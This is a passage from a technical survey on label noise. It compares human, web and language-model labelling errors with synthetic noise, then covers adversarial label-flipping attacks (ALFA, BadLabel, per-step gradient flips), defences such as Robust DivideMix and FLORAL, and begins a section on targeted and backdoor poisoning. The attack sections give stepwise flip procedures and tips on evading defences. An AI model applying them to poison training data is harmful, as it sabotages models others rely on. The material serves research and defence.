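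The tiny p-values overstate the evidence, because the ten repetitions reuse the same images and labels but the t-test treats them as independent. The conclusion for CIFAR-10N still holds, since nine of the ten classes support it. The researchers suggest that noise in the other half of the CIFAR-100N classes may depend only on class. That is possible, but a CIFAR-100N cluster has only about 100 images, compared with 1,000 in CIFAR-10N, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

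### What human errors cost a network

The researchers trained the same network from scratch on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same class matrix. Both sets of labels have the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes, so any difference in accuracy comes from which images are mislabeled. The table gives the test accuracy of standard training, in percent.

| Label set | Wrong labels | Human errors | Synthetic errors |
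|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | none | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.03% | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, first label | 17.23% | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.21% | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | none | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | 40.20% | 55.5 | 56.7 |

On CIFAR-10, human label errors reduce accuracy more than synthetic ones, and the gap grows from 4.4 points to 9.0 as the noise increases. Per wrong label, though, human errors do the most damage in the aggregate set, where 9% of the labels are wrong. They reduce accuracy there by 5.2 points, against 0.8 for synthetic errors, a ratio of more than six. In the "worst" set the ratio is about 2.5. Majority voting removes individual slips and leaves mostly errors that two or three people shared, probably on images that mislead people in the same way.

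The gap also depends on the training method. On the "worst" labels it was 7.1 points for forward correction, 2.6 for a later version of Co-teaching, and a point or less for DivideMix. ELR, which adds a penalty to discourage memorisation, did 1.6 points better on the human labels than on simulated noise. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were about a point in either direction, which for many methods was no larger than the variation between runs.

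### Wrong images from web searches

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) reached a nearly opposite result with errors from the web in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. They started from two clean datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). For each class they collected Google image search results, mostly by searching for the class name. They asked three to five workers per image whether its label was correct, and gathered about 800,000 answers for 212,588 images. They then replaced a share of the original training images with wrongly labelled web images, at ten rates from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they made a second series that kept the original images but changed the same share of labels at random to other classes.

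Web errors differ from flipped labels in several ways. The wrong images resemble the class, because a search engine returned them for its name. Some images are also more likely to be wrong than others. For example, a Honda Civic is easy to confuse with an Accord from the side but not from the front. Many of the wrong images belong to no class in the dataset, so much of this noise is open-set. The wrong results for "ladybug", for instance, include flies and other insects that Mini-ImageNet has no label for. This is "hard" open-set noise, in which the image resembles the class it is labeled as.

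The next table lists the best accuracy reached during standard training, followed by the final accuracy. "Fine-tuned" networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Noise rate | Random flips, best / last | Web errors, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 40% | 56.9 / 43.5 | 64.5 / 54.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 80% | 25.9 / 14.0 | 48.8 / 39.8 |
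| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 40% | 81.6 / 61.0 | 80.7 / 74.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 80% | 76.1 / 19.7 | 76.3 / 64.6 |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40% | 40.4 / 37.2 | 77.4 / 76.9 |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 40% | 69.3 / 56.8 | 82.2 / 81.4 |

(The detailed tables for the cars are both captioned as training from scratch, but their averages match the two training settings separately.)

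At the end of training, the networks did better with web errors than with random flips in every row. The advantage is very large on the cars, where a network trained from scratch on 40% random flips barely learned the task. When judged by best accuracy, however, fine-tuned networks on Mini-ImageNet score the same under both kinds of noise, even at 80%. The starting weights probably explain this, since Mini-ImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet and the network had already learned them from clean labels.

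Accuracy also fell much less from the best epoch to the last under web noise than under random flips, and on the car images it hardly fell at all. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that networks may not learn the correct patterns first under web noise, so stopping training early helps little. Methods designed for noisy labels also improved accuracy less under web noise. At 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues' own method, MentorMix, raised the best accuracy of standard training by 16.3 points under random flips and by 2.4 points under web noise. They concluded that web noise harms standard training less than random flips do but is harder to overcome.

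Web images may differ in style from the originals, so a network could tell them apart for reasons unrelated to the labels. To check this, the researchers built a version whose correct and incorrect images all came from the web. Final accuracy again varied far less with the noise rate than under random flips, so a difference in style cannot explain the result.

### Why one study finds real noise harder and another milder

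In every experiment in the next table, 40% of the labels are wrong. The last column is the accuracy of standard training on real errors minus its accuracy on synthetic errors, in percentage points, so a positive number means that the real errors did less harm. For the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, this column uses last accuracy.

| Real errors | Synthetic errors | Classes | Training | Difference |
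|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | flips with the same class matrix | 10 | from scratch | −9.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | flips with the same class matrix | 100 | from scratch | −1.2 |
| CIFAR-100N | symmetric flips | 100 | fine-tuned | −2.6 |
| Web images, Mini-ImageNet | symmetric flips | 100 | from scratch | +11.2 |
| Web images, Mini-ImageNet | symmetric flips | 100 | fine-tuned | +13.0 |
| Web images, Stanford Cars | symmetric flips | 196 | from scratch | +39.7 |
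| Web images, Stanford Cars | symmetric flips | 196 | fine-tuned | +24.6 |

The third row comes from *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained network for 15 epochs.

The disagreement most likely comes from the kinds of images that are mislabelled. The noise rate doesn't explain it, because it is the same throughout, and neither does fine-tuning, which changes the size of the difference but not its sign. In CIFAR-N, a mislabelled image still shows one of the tested classes, so a network that learns to call a blurred truck "automobile" will repeat the mistake on the test set. In the web datasets, many of the mislabelled images are open-set, such as a fly labelled "ladybug", and the experiments of Feng and colleagues suggest that such noise harms standard training less when the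 test set holds only the allowed classes.

Results also depend on the type of synthetic noise. In the CIFAR-N comparison, the synthetic noise confuses each pair of classes at exactly the rates found in the human labels, which isolates the effect of which images people mislabel. Random flips instead give a car the name of any of 195 other car models, and a network can fit those labels only by memorising individual images.

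The number of classes helps explain why the gap within CIFAR-N falls from nine points with ten classes to about one with a hundred. Class-dependent flips that copy the CIFAR-100N matrix are already damaging because they make a wrong label the most common one for some classes, so the choice of which images to mislabel can add less. These explanations are inferences, because none of the experiments compared human errors and web errors on the same images against the same synthetic noise.

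Later results support part of the summary by Jiang and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100N, which has human labels, standard training scored 56.8%, within the range of 53.4% to 59.4% that it reached under three kinds of synthetic noise at 40%. DivideMix scored 72.9% on the human labels, against 83.1% under symmetric noise, 81.3% under instance-dependent noise and 66.6% under asymmetric noise. So human errors, too, can be no worse than synthetic ones for standard training but harder to correct than some of them. The advice of Jiang and colleagues to start from a strong pretrained model also holds up. IDO, the new method of Zhang and colleagues, scored 73.6% on CIFAR-100N with a ResNet-50 and 81.4% with ViT-B/16, a larger network of a newer type.

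### Clothing1M and WebVision

Two older datasets contain real labelling errors, and researchers cannot set the error rate. Clothing1M, which Chen and colleagues analysed, contains photographs from shopping websites. About 38% of its labels appear to be wrong, based on a manually checked subset. WebVision has about 2.4 million images, which its makers collected by searching Google and Flickr for the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues put its noise rate at about 20%. Most training images in both datasets have no verified label, so researchers can compare methods' final accuracies but cannot check which wrong labels a method caught.

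Methods for handling label noise tend to bring small gains on these datasets. IDO improved on standard training by about five points on both Clothing1M and a 50-class part of WebVision, compared with 24 points on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. MentorMix raised accuracy on the full WebVision from 70.9% to 74.3%. The gains are small partly because these errors harm standard training less than simulated noise does.

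### Doctors, screening staff and radiology reports

Medical images have a different kind of label error, because labelling them takes training and even experts disagree. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on three datasets with real-world label errors.

- **DRTiD** contains 3,100 photographs of the retina from community screening, graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Community health workers supplied the training labels, and a consensus of experts supplied the reference grades.
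- **Kaggle DR+** is a large set of retinal photographs with the same five grades, which more than ten ophthalmologists helped to relabel. Its errors are what remains after expert review.
- **CheXpert** contains 224,316 chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from radiologists' written reports. Eight radiologists labelled the test set independently.

Most noise generators imitate an inexpert annotator, but real label errors also arise in other ways. In CheXpert, errors can come from the report, from the program that reads it, or from the rules for preparing the data. The benchmark follows the common practice of treating an uncertain finding as absent, and then keeps only images with a single finding. An X-ray with definite fluid in the lungs and possible fluid around them would therefore be labelled only as fluid in the lungs. This error is the same every time, so more data would not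 average it out.

Twenty-two of the 30 combinations of method and dataset had lower last accuracy than standard training. On Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert, only symmetric cross-entropy and CDR, which restrains the network parameters that seem to fit noise, beat standard training. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the failure to class imbalance. Images of rare conditions keep a high loss even when their labels are correct, so methods that select examples by loss discard them. The same thing happened when the researchers added synthetic noise to an imbalanced set of skin photographs, so the failures on real data do not show that real annotation errors are inherently harder to handle.

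The retinal data are also an exception to the claim that real noise leaves little gap between best and last accuracy. On DRTiD, standard training peaked at 61.5% accuracy and ended at 46.4%, a drop typical of heavy synthetic noise. With only 1,600 training images, a large network can memorise the errors quickly.

### Labels written by language models

Large language models now label much of the text on which smaller models train. Random errors in these labels partly cancel over many examples, but systematic errors teach the smaller model the wrong rule. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation with no consistent direction, such as the differences between answers when a model samples its output, and systematic error as a predictable deviation, such as always misclassifying a certain topic. *Enhancing LLM-Based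 Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) instead attributes systematic errors to ambiguity in the task and random errors to the particular annotator, including the errors of a badly tuned model. A model that misreads one topic every time therefore makes systematic errors under the first definition and "random" ones under the second. The first definition suits this section because it depends on whether the errors have a pattern that a trained model could learn.

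The most detailed evidence comes from named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and other things in text. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had two language models annotate four datasets under several prompting methods. They sorted the errors into missed names, invented names, names given the wrong type and names marked with the wrong boundaries.

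The errors had a clear pattern that changed with the dataset and the prompt. On BC5CDR, a dataset of diseases and chemicals, 49% to 63% of the errors were missed names and under 1% were wrong types. On news text, wrong types made up 50% of the same model's errors with one prompt and 29% with another, while invented names ranged from 16% to 43%. A single transition matrix for "language-model noise" would therefore be wrong for most datasets.

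Smaller models learned these errors. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names the model found.

| Dataset | Language model itself | Small model, its labels | Small model, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
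| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small model had the capacity to do better, as the last column shows, but it scored within about three points of its teacher every time. When label errors are random, a student can become much more accurate than its labels, as happens in standard training on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise before the model memorises the errors. The small gaps between the students and the language model suggest that the language model's errors are mostly systematic, although Merdjanovska and colleagues did not label the same text repeatedly to measure the random part directly.

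Remedies that took the pattern of errors into account did better than general ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues modified the loss to ignore some of the words on which the small model and the label disagree. On BC5CDR, where F1 was 69.6 without this change, a single rule for all disagreements lowered it to 64.4, while a rule only for missed names raised it to 70.7. On Wikigold, they used a prompt that produced labels in which 64% of the errors were invented names, and a rule for those errors raised F1 from 60.2 to 64.8.

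Other researchers use language models to simulate realistic noise. In the benchmark described in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025), a language model labels items in a network, such as books in 12 categories, from their text. The benchmark then applies every other noise type at the model's error rate, so that comparisons are fair. This approach assumes that language models err as people do, and *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) gives reason to be cautious about that. In tasks that involved marking passages of text, the researchers judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations correct and 45.3% of 108 human ones. Although these rates are similar, the correct model annotations shared only 24% of their characters with the human ones. The models also tended to flag stray markup and rounded numbers as errors, which is a systematic fault. The samples are small and the researchers'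 judgement was the standard, but the results show that human labels are not a safe reference for this kind of task.

Text benchmarks can also preserve the errors of individual people. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents TRIVIA+, a benchmark for detecting unsupported statements by language models, which includes training labels with several kinds of noise. One kind comes from automatic detectors, often a language model acting as judge. The "dissenting worker" set replaces the final labels with one annotator's labels wherever they differ, which imitates someone with a gap in training. The "dissenting label" set draws differing labels at random from all annotators, which imitates poor quality control. Another set flips labels at random for comparison. The two dissenting sets and the random set each have 15% noise. Both dissenting sets contain mistakes that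 people really made, and the dissenting worker's errors are the most likely to be systematic because they all reflect one person's misunderstanding.

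## How can labels be chosen to lower a model's accuracy as much as possible?

An attacker creates adversarial labels by choosing which labels to change, and what to change them to, so that a classifier trained on the result makes as many errors as possible on new inputs. Security researchers call this an availability attack, because it leaves the user without a working model. The attacker doesn't alter the inputs or add or remove examples. A budget limits the share of labels the attacker may change, because without one the attacker could relabel every class as the next one and bring accuracy close to zero.

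Threat models differ most in what the attacker knows. A paid annotator may see only the images they are asked to label. In other threat models, the attacker knows the whole training set and its correct labels, or the classifier's parameters at every step of training.

The noise models in earlier sections produce each example's label separately or by a fixed ranking. An attacker chooses the labels jointly, because the damage from mislabeling one dog image depends on which other dog images have the same wrong label. A transition matrix T(x) can represent the resulting labels, with a single 1 in each row, but not how the attacker chose them.

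El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, list situations in which someone could change labels but not inputs. An intruder might alter a labelling tool, an employee of a data supplier might have access only to the label fields, or one person might control several crowd workers. The same mathematics can also be used to stress-test a training method when there is no attacker. Random noise at a 40% rate shows how the method copes with one pattern of errors, and optimised noise at the same rate shows how much worse another pattern could be. Stress testing is the more realistic use for most of the methods below.

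### Label flips against support vector machines

Researchers first developed these attacks against support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin on either side. It allows some examples to violate the margin but penalizes each violation. Only the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine the boundary. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, allows the boundary to curve. The common RBF kernel bases this score on the distance between the inputs.

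In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) had in mind spam filters and intrusion detectors, where an opponent has good reason to corrupt the training data. They proposed a rule of thumb for choosing which labels to flip, and a correction to the kernel matrix that makes the SVM less sensitive to flips. The correction assumes symmetric noise, in which every label flips independently with the same probability, whereas an attacker would choose which labels to flip.

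A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, stated the attacker's problem exactly. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, let cᵢ be the cost of that flip, and let C be the budget. The attacker wants to

maximise Σ V(y, f_z(x)) over the test examples (x, y), subject to Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C,

where V is the loss and f_z is the classifier that the defender gets by training on the flipped labels. The difficulty lies in f_z, because every choice of flips requires a new round of training. To choose the best 20 flips among 300 examples, one would have to compare more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. The researchers tried it, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

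ALFA, an approximate method, looks for a set of labels that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. With such labels, retraining moves the decision boundary to match the false ones. ALFA alternates between training an SVM on the current labels and choosing new labels given that SVM, and standard software can solve both problems. It usually converges within ten rounds and takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

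Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip. Random flips represent ordinary noise. Flipping the examples nearest the boundary imitates a careless annotator who gets the difficult cases wrong, and flipping the furthest ones imitates a malicious annotator who mislabels the obvious cases. The table gives the test error in percent when 20 of 100 training labels are wrong, for points in a plane where the best boundary is either a line or a parabola.

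| Data and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear kernel | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Line, RBF kernel | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabola, linear kernel | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabola, RBF kernel | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

Random flips do little harm, except with the linear kernel on the parabola, which it cannot fit anyway. The furthest flips do more harm than the nearest in every row, and Oyen and colleagues later found the same for neural networks. ALFA does the most harm because it accounts for how the flips will change the SVM. On many of ten real datasets with 200 training examples each, 20 ALFA flips were enough to raise the error of an RBF-kernel SVM to 50%, no better than guessing.

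With larger budgets, furthest-first flipping sometimes pushed the error above 50%. That is a mistake by the attacker, because the user of a two-class model that is wrong 60% of the time can reverse its answers and get 60% right. ALFA kept the error near 50%. Xiao and colleagues also attacked an SVM that used the kernel correction of Biggio and colleagues. It resisted random flips, but ALFA still greatly increased its error.

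These training sets are tiny. As the training set grew, the share of labels that an attacker must flip to reach 50% error stayed roughly constant with a linear kernel but rose with the RBF kernel, so the 10% figure probably overstates the danger to a model trained on tens of thousands of examples. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) extended the attack with further heuristics, again for both linear and non-linear SVMs.

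### BadLabel: choosing the least plausible labels

Retraining an SVM on 300 points takes moments, but retraining a deep network for every candidate set of labels is out of the question. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, avoid the retraining. They look for the labels that have the highest loss under networks trained on the correct labels:

maximise the average over networks f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ′, f(xᵢ)), with exactly a share ρ of the labels yᵢ′ wrong.

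To approximate "all networks", they use the successive states of one network during training. The procedure starts from correctly labelled data and gives every image an affinity score for each class. At the start the score is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The network then trains on the correct labels, for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, and after each epoch the scores change by

z ← z − α ∇_Y ℓ(Y, f(X)),

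where Y holds the labels and α = 0.1. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the label entry for class j is −log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of that class. So each epoch lowers the score of class j by 0.1 times the loss that the image would have if its label were j. The procedure then rescales the scores.

Suppose the network gives a clear photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.099 for "cat" and 0.001 for "truck". Before rescaling, BadLabel lowers the scores for these classes by 0.01, 0.23 and 0.69. For a blurred photograph of a dog with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it lowers the score for "truck" by only 0.16. After the last epoch, BadLabel ranks the images by their lowest score and relabels the first share ρ of them, giving each image its lowest-scoring class. The clear photograph is relabeled "truck", while the blurred one probably keeps its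 label.

BadLabel does the reverse of Chen and colleagues' generator, which flips the most ambiguous images to their most plausible wrong class. It chooses its labels once, before training starts, and the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network. Labels that Zhang and colleagues computed with one type of network also severely lowered the accuracy of another.

BadLabel is unlikely to be the worst possible noise at a given rate. Its objective is based on networks trained on correct labels, so, like furthest-first flipping, it does not account for how a network changes when it trains on the wrong ones. As an attack it would also be easy to notice, because anyone checking a sample would spot a clear photograph of a dog labelled "truck". Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could do great harm with a small number of such labels, but the lowest rate in their experiments is 20%.

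### Why small-loss selection picks the wrong examples

Small-loss selection relies on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones. With 40% BadLabel noise on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong labels tended to have the lower loss after five epochs. By the tenth epoch, when DivideMix starts to sort the examples, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable by loss. DivideMix's best accuracy at this noise rate was 58%, compared with 95% under symmetric noise.

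The reversal happens because of where the wrong labels lie. Zhang and colleagues drew a two-dimensional example with three classes, in which BadLabel's wrong labels cluster far from the class boundaries. Images that look alike also tend to have the same least plausible class, so clear photographs of dogs would mostly get the same wrong label. That label would then be the most common one among those photographs, even if 60% of all dogs are still labelled "dog", and a network first learns the most common label among similar images.

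The correctly labelled images are the ones that were less clear to the network, so they would have a fairly high loss early in training under any labels. A method that keeps the low-loss examples therefore keeps the clear images with wrong labels and discards the unclear ones with right labels. Co-teaching and DivideMix train a second network, but this helps little when both networks learn the same false pattern in the same order.

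### Robust DivideMix

The reply from Zhang and colleagues, Robust DivideMix, changes the labels on purpose to separate the groups again. After a short period of standard training (four epochs for BadLabel noise on CIFAR-10), it perturbs each recorded label in the direction that raises the loss:

Ỹ = Y′ + λ ∇_{Y′} ℓ(Y′, f(X)),

where Y′ holds the recorded labels and λ is the step size. With cross-entropy, this adds −λ log pⱼ to the entry for every class j. Zhang and colleagues then compute losses from hard labels. If the hard label is the largest entry of the perturbed row, a little algebra shows when the label changes. It does so if the recorded class is more than e^(1/λ) times as probable as the least probable class. For λ = 0.8, the factor is 3.5.

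For example, a network that has already fitted an image of a dog mislabelled "truck" might give "truck" a probability of 0.6 and the least likely class, "ship", 0.01. The ratio of these probabilities is 60, so the label changes to "ship" and the loss rises from 0.5 to 4.6. For an unclear image of a dog that is labelled correctly but not yet learned, the network might give "dog" a probability of 0.15 and the least likely class 0.05. The ratio is 3, so the label stays the same and the loss remains 1.9. The perturbation therefore moves the mislabelled image's loss from below that of the correctly labelled image to well above it.

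The rest of the method resembles DivideMix, except that the first division of the data uses the perturbed losses. The two networks train on this division for one epoch. The method then returns to ordinary losses, because the perturbation is hard to control and a few wrong labels among the trusted examples can ruin training. It tries to divide the data again in each later epoch. If the losses form a single lump, the fit of the two bell curves converges slowly, and the method keeps the previous division to avoid a bad one.

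Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time. The table shows the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with BadLabel noise, averaged over the last ten epochs.

| Version | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| Without label perturbation | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| Without rejecting bad divisions | 51.2 | 12.1 |
| With the ordinary mixture model of DivideMix | 73.5 | 21.9 |

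Each component helps, but rejecting bad divisions helps more than the perturbation, which is the method's distinctive feature. The version without perturbation does better at 60% noise than at 40%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. The complete method has a standard deviation of about four points at both noise rates.

The method's weakness is that its step size λ has to suit the noise. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for ordinary noise on CIFAR-10, and to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 for BadLabel at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The condition above suggests why no single value works for every kind of noise. The perturbation raises the loss on whatever labels the network fits confidently. Under BadLabel those are the wrong labels, but under symmetric noise they are the correct ones, so λ has to be small enough that only a ratio above 148 triggers a change. Setting λ to 1.0 under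 symmetric noise lowered the best accuracy from 86.5% to 70.1%, averaged over noise rates. Setting λ to 0.2 under 60% BadLabel lowered the best accuracy from 76.5% to 45.3%, which is worse than the 68.0% without any perturbation. To choose λ, a user would need to know the kind of noise and its rate, or have clean labels to test on.

### Choosing labels afresh at every step

BadLabel and ALFA produce a fixed set of wrong labels, whereas El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study an attacker who chooses wrong labels afresh at every training step. An image labelled "frog" in one epoch may therefore be labelled "truck" in another. In their distributed learning setting, many workers compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them to update a shared model. In each round, the attacker controls a share k of the batch and can change at most a share b of the labels in that share, so at most kb of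 the batch's labels are wrong. The attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients but cannot send a false gradient.

Each round, the attacker wants the gradient that the server receives to point as far as possible away from the honest gradient Δ. For multi-class logistic regression, which has one row of weights per class, the solution is exact. The gradient for the weights of class j is

(1/N) Σₙ (pⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾ − Tⱼₙ) x⁽ⁿ⁾,

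where pⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the predicted probability of class j for example n, and Tⱼₙ is 1 if example n has label j and 0 otherwise. Labels enter this sum one at a time, so the attacker can treat each example separately:

1. For each example x under the attacker's control, compute ⟨Δ_c, x⟩ for every class c. This number is large when the honest update would lower the model's score for class c on x.
2. Take the class with the largest value as the candidate wrong label.
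3. Subtract the value for the true class, which gives the gain from flipping this example.
4. Flip the examples with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out.

The attacker therefore gives x the label that an honest update would move away from. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice within the budget does better in that round. The proof does not cover all of training, where a flip that looks weak in one round might do more harm later.

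The reported tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, over six runs of 200 epochs, show that changing only 5% of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Randomly flipping the same number of labels generally did less harm. The attack also worked on a small two-layer neural network, which the proof does not cover.

An attacker who flips a fixed number of labels usually does more damage when choosing them from a larger pool of examples. If 5% of the labels in a batch of 64 are wrong, that is about three flips. An attacker with access to half the batch can pick the three most damaging flips among 32 examples, while one with access to only three examples has to flip all three, even if this does little damage. This suggests that a data buyer should worry about how many labels one person has access to, as well as how many look wrong.

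Distributed training systems often limit the effect of outliers by replacing the average gradient with a less sensitive statistic, such as the median of each entry, or by rejecting gradients of unusual size. The label flips still did damage under the median and under an average that drops the top and bottom 10% of values, nearly as much as an established attack in which malicious workers send invented gradients. When the inputs had equal length, the gradients from the attacker's data were on average 0.04% to 2.8% larger than honest ones, so a check on size would not catch them. They probably look ordinary because they come from real images with permitted labels.

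Assuming that the attacker can see the full model is a strong assumption. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who can't could train a substitute model on the data they control and choose label flips against it, but they did not test this. An attack that changes its labels every round also cannot be applied directly to a downloaded dataset, where each image's label is fixed.

### Training against simulated flips

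An SVM's own weights show which labels matter most to it. The SVM classifies an input x by the sign of

Σⱼ aⱼ yⱼ K(x, xⱼ) + b,

where K is the kernel, yⱼ is the label of training example j (+1 or −1), and the weight aⱼ lies between 0 and a fixed limit. Most weights are zero, and the examples with large weights hold the boundary in place. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, use these weights in a defence called FLORAL, which trains an SVM against a simulated attacker. Each round has three steps:

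1. The simulated attacker ranks the training examples by weight and takes those at the top, twice as many as the number of flips allowed.
2. It flips a random half of them.
3. The SVM takes one gradient step as if the flipped labels were correct, then moves its weights to the nearest values that satisfy the usual SVM constraints.

Over many rounds, the SVM learns a boundary that does not depend heavily on any small group of labels. Flipping a wrong label in a two-class problem corrects it, so if the training data already contain wrong labels, some of the simulated flips will fix them. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL repaired 25% to 35% of the wrong labels this way.

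They tested it on Moon, an artificial set of 2,000 points in a plane, and on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. On IMDB, the SVMs used features from RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task. The table gives the final test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The neural network is a small one for Moon and RoBERTa for IMDB.

| Training labels | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Neural network |
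|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, clean | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Moon, 20% flipped | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| Moon, 25% flipped | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 |
| IMDB, clean | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| IMDB, 25% flipped | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| IMDB, 40% flipped | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 |

On Moon, FLORAL clearly improves on a plain SVM. On IMDB with 40% of labels flipped, it beats RoBERTa by nine points but the plain SVM by less than one, so almost all of its lead over RoBERTa comes from using an SVM. The flips on IMDB also did far less harm than ALFA's did to small SVMs. The IMDB training set is much larger, and Bal and colleagues picked influential reviews without working out how the model would respond to the flips.

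Bal and colleagues designed FLORAL to train against flips of the support vectors, arguing that flips far from the boundary are easy to recognise and that soft-margin SVMs tolerate outliers. Xiao and colleagues, however, had found distant flips more damaging than near ones. The Moon data in the table contain flips far from a linear classifier's boundary, so FLORAL's good results there are evidence that it can withstand an attack other than the one it trains against. Bal and colleagues also report gains against ALFA on Moon and MNIST, but caution that no fixed defence is likely to work against every attack.

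### Honest and hostile annotators together

A hostile annotator on a crowdsourcing site cannot see any model's gradients and works alongside honest people who also make mistakes. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* includes this mixture in its model of separate annotators, which it calls labeler-dependent noise. Honest annotators give their best guess, while hostile ones give their second-best, which is usually the wrong answer easiest to mistake for the right one. Occasionally the best guess is wrong and the second-best is right, so a hostile annotator gives the correct label. This method needs no optimisation, and its wrong labels are much harder for a reviewer to spot than BadLabel's, because a dog labelled "cat" looks like an honest mistake.

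In the experiments, neural networks act as the annotators. Each one trains on its own small set of correctly labelled images, then labels a separate part of the remaining data, so every image has one label. MNIST has ten annotators, and the honest ones have an error rate of about 7.6%. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, has five, with an honest error rate of about 9%. The experiments test two attacks. In data flooding, one hostile annotator supplies up to 49,000 labels on MNIST, while the nine honest annotators together supply 9,000. In the multiple-adversaries attack, every annotator labels the same number of images, but up to nine of the ten are hostile.

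DivideMix failed under both attacks as the number of hostile labels grew, as did SEAL and PLC, two methods designed for instance-dependent noise. At the largest flood, nearly 80% of the MNIST labels are wrong, and most of them name the digit that looks most like the true one. No method that sees only the pooled labels could be expected to recover from that. The identity of the annotators provides the missing information, and the proposed defence uses it in three stages:

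1. For each annotator, train a model on that annotator's labels, with everyone else's images as unlabelled data. The model predicts what the annotator would have said about every image.
2. Combine the real and predicted labels, ten per image on MNIST, with an algorithm that estimates the true label from many unreliable opinions.
3. Train DivideMix on the combined labels to deal with the honest mistakes that remain.

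This defeats flooding because an annotator with 49,000 labels still has only one opinion per image. Accuracy stayed high even under the largest floods. Without the third stage, the defence still protected against the hostile annotator but let honest errors through. The defence fails when most annotators are hostile, because the majority opinion is then wrong. Someone who could open many accounts would therefore do better to spread the labels among them than to flood from one. The defence also requires a record of who labelled what, which many published datasets do not include.

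## How can wrong labels change chosen predictions while accuracy stays the same?

An attack that ruins a classifier shows up in its measured accuracy, but some attackers want only one particular mistake, such as classifying trucks as cars, from a model that otherwise works. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on training data by their goal. Untargeted attacks lower accuracy on all inputs. Targeted attacks change the prediction for chosen inputs, such as the members of one class. Backdoor attacks make the model give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern over a photograph, but the model stays accurate otherwise. An attacker can pursue any of these goals by changing only labels.

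### Forty-eight trucks

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tests a targeted attack on a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. The data are about 9,600 recordings from street junctions in Melbourne, in six classes, of which cars make up 84.4% and trucks 2.7%. The attack relabels some of the training trucks as cars and leaves the sound files unchanged, which is pair flipping in one direction for one class. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column is the share of correctly labelled test trucks that the model classified as cars.

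| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | Overall accuracy | Trucks called "car" |
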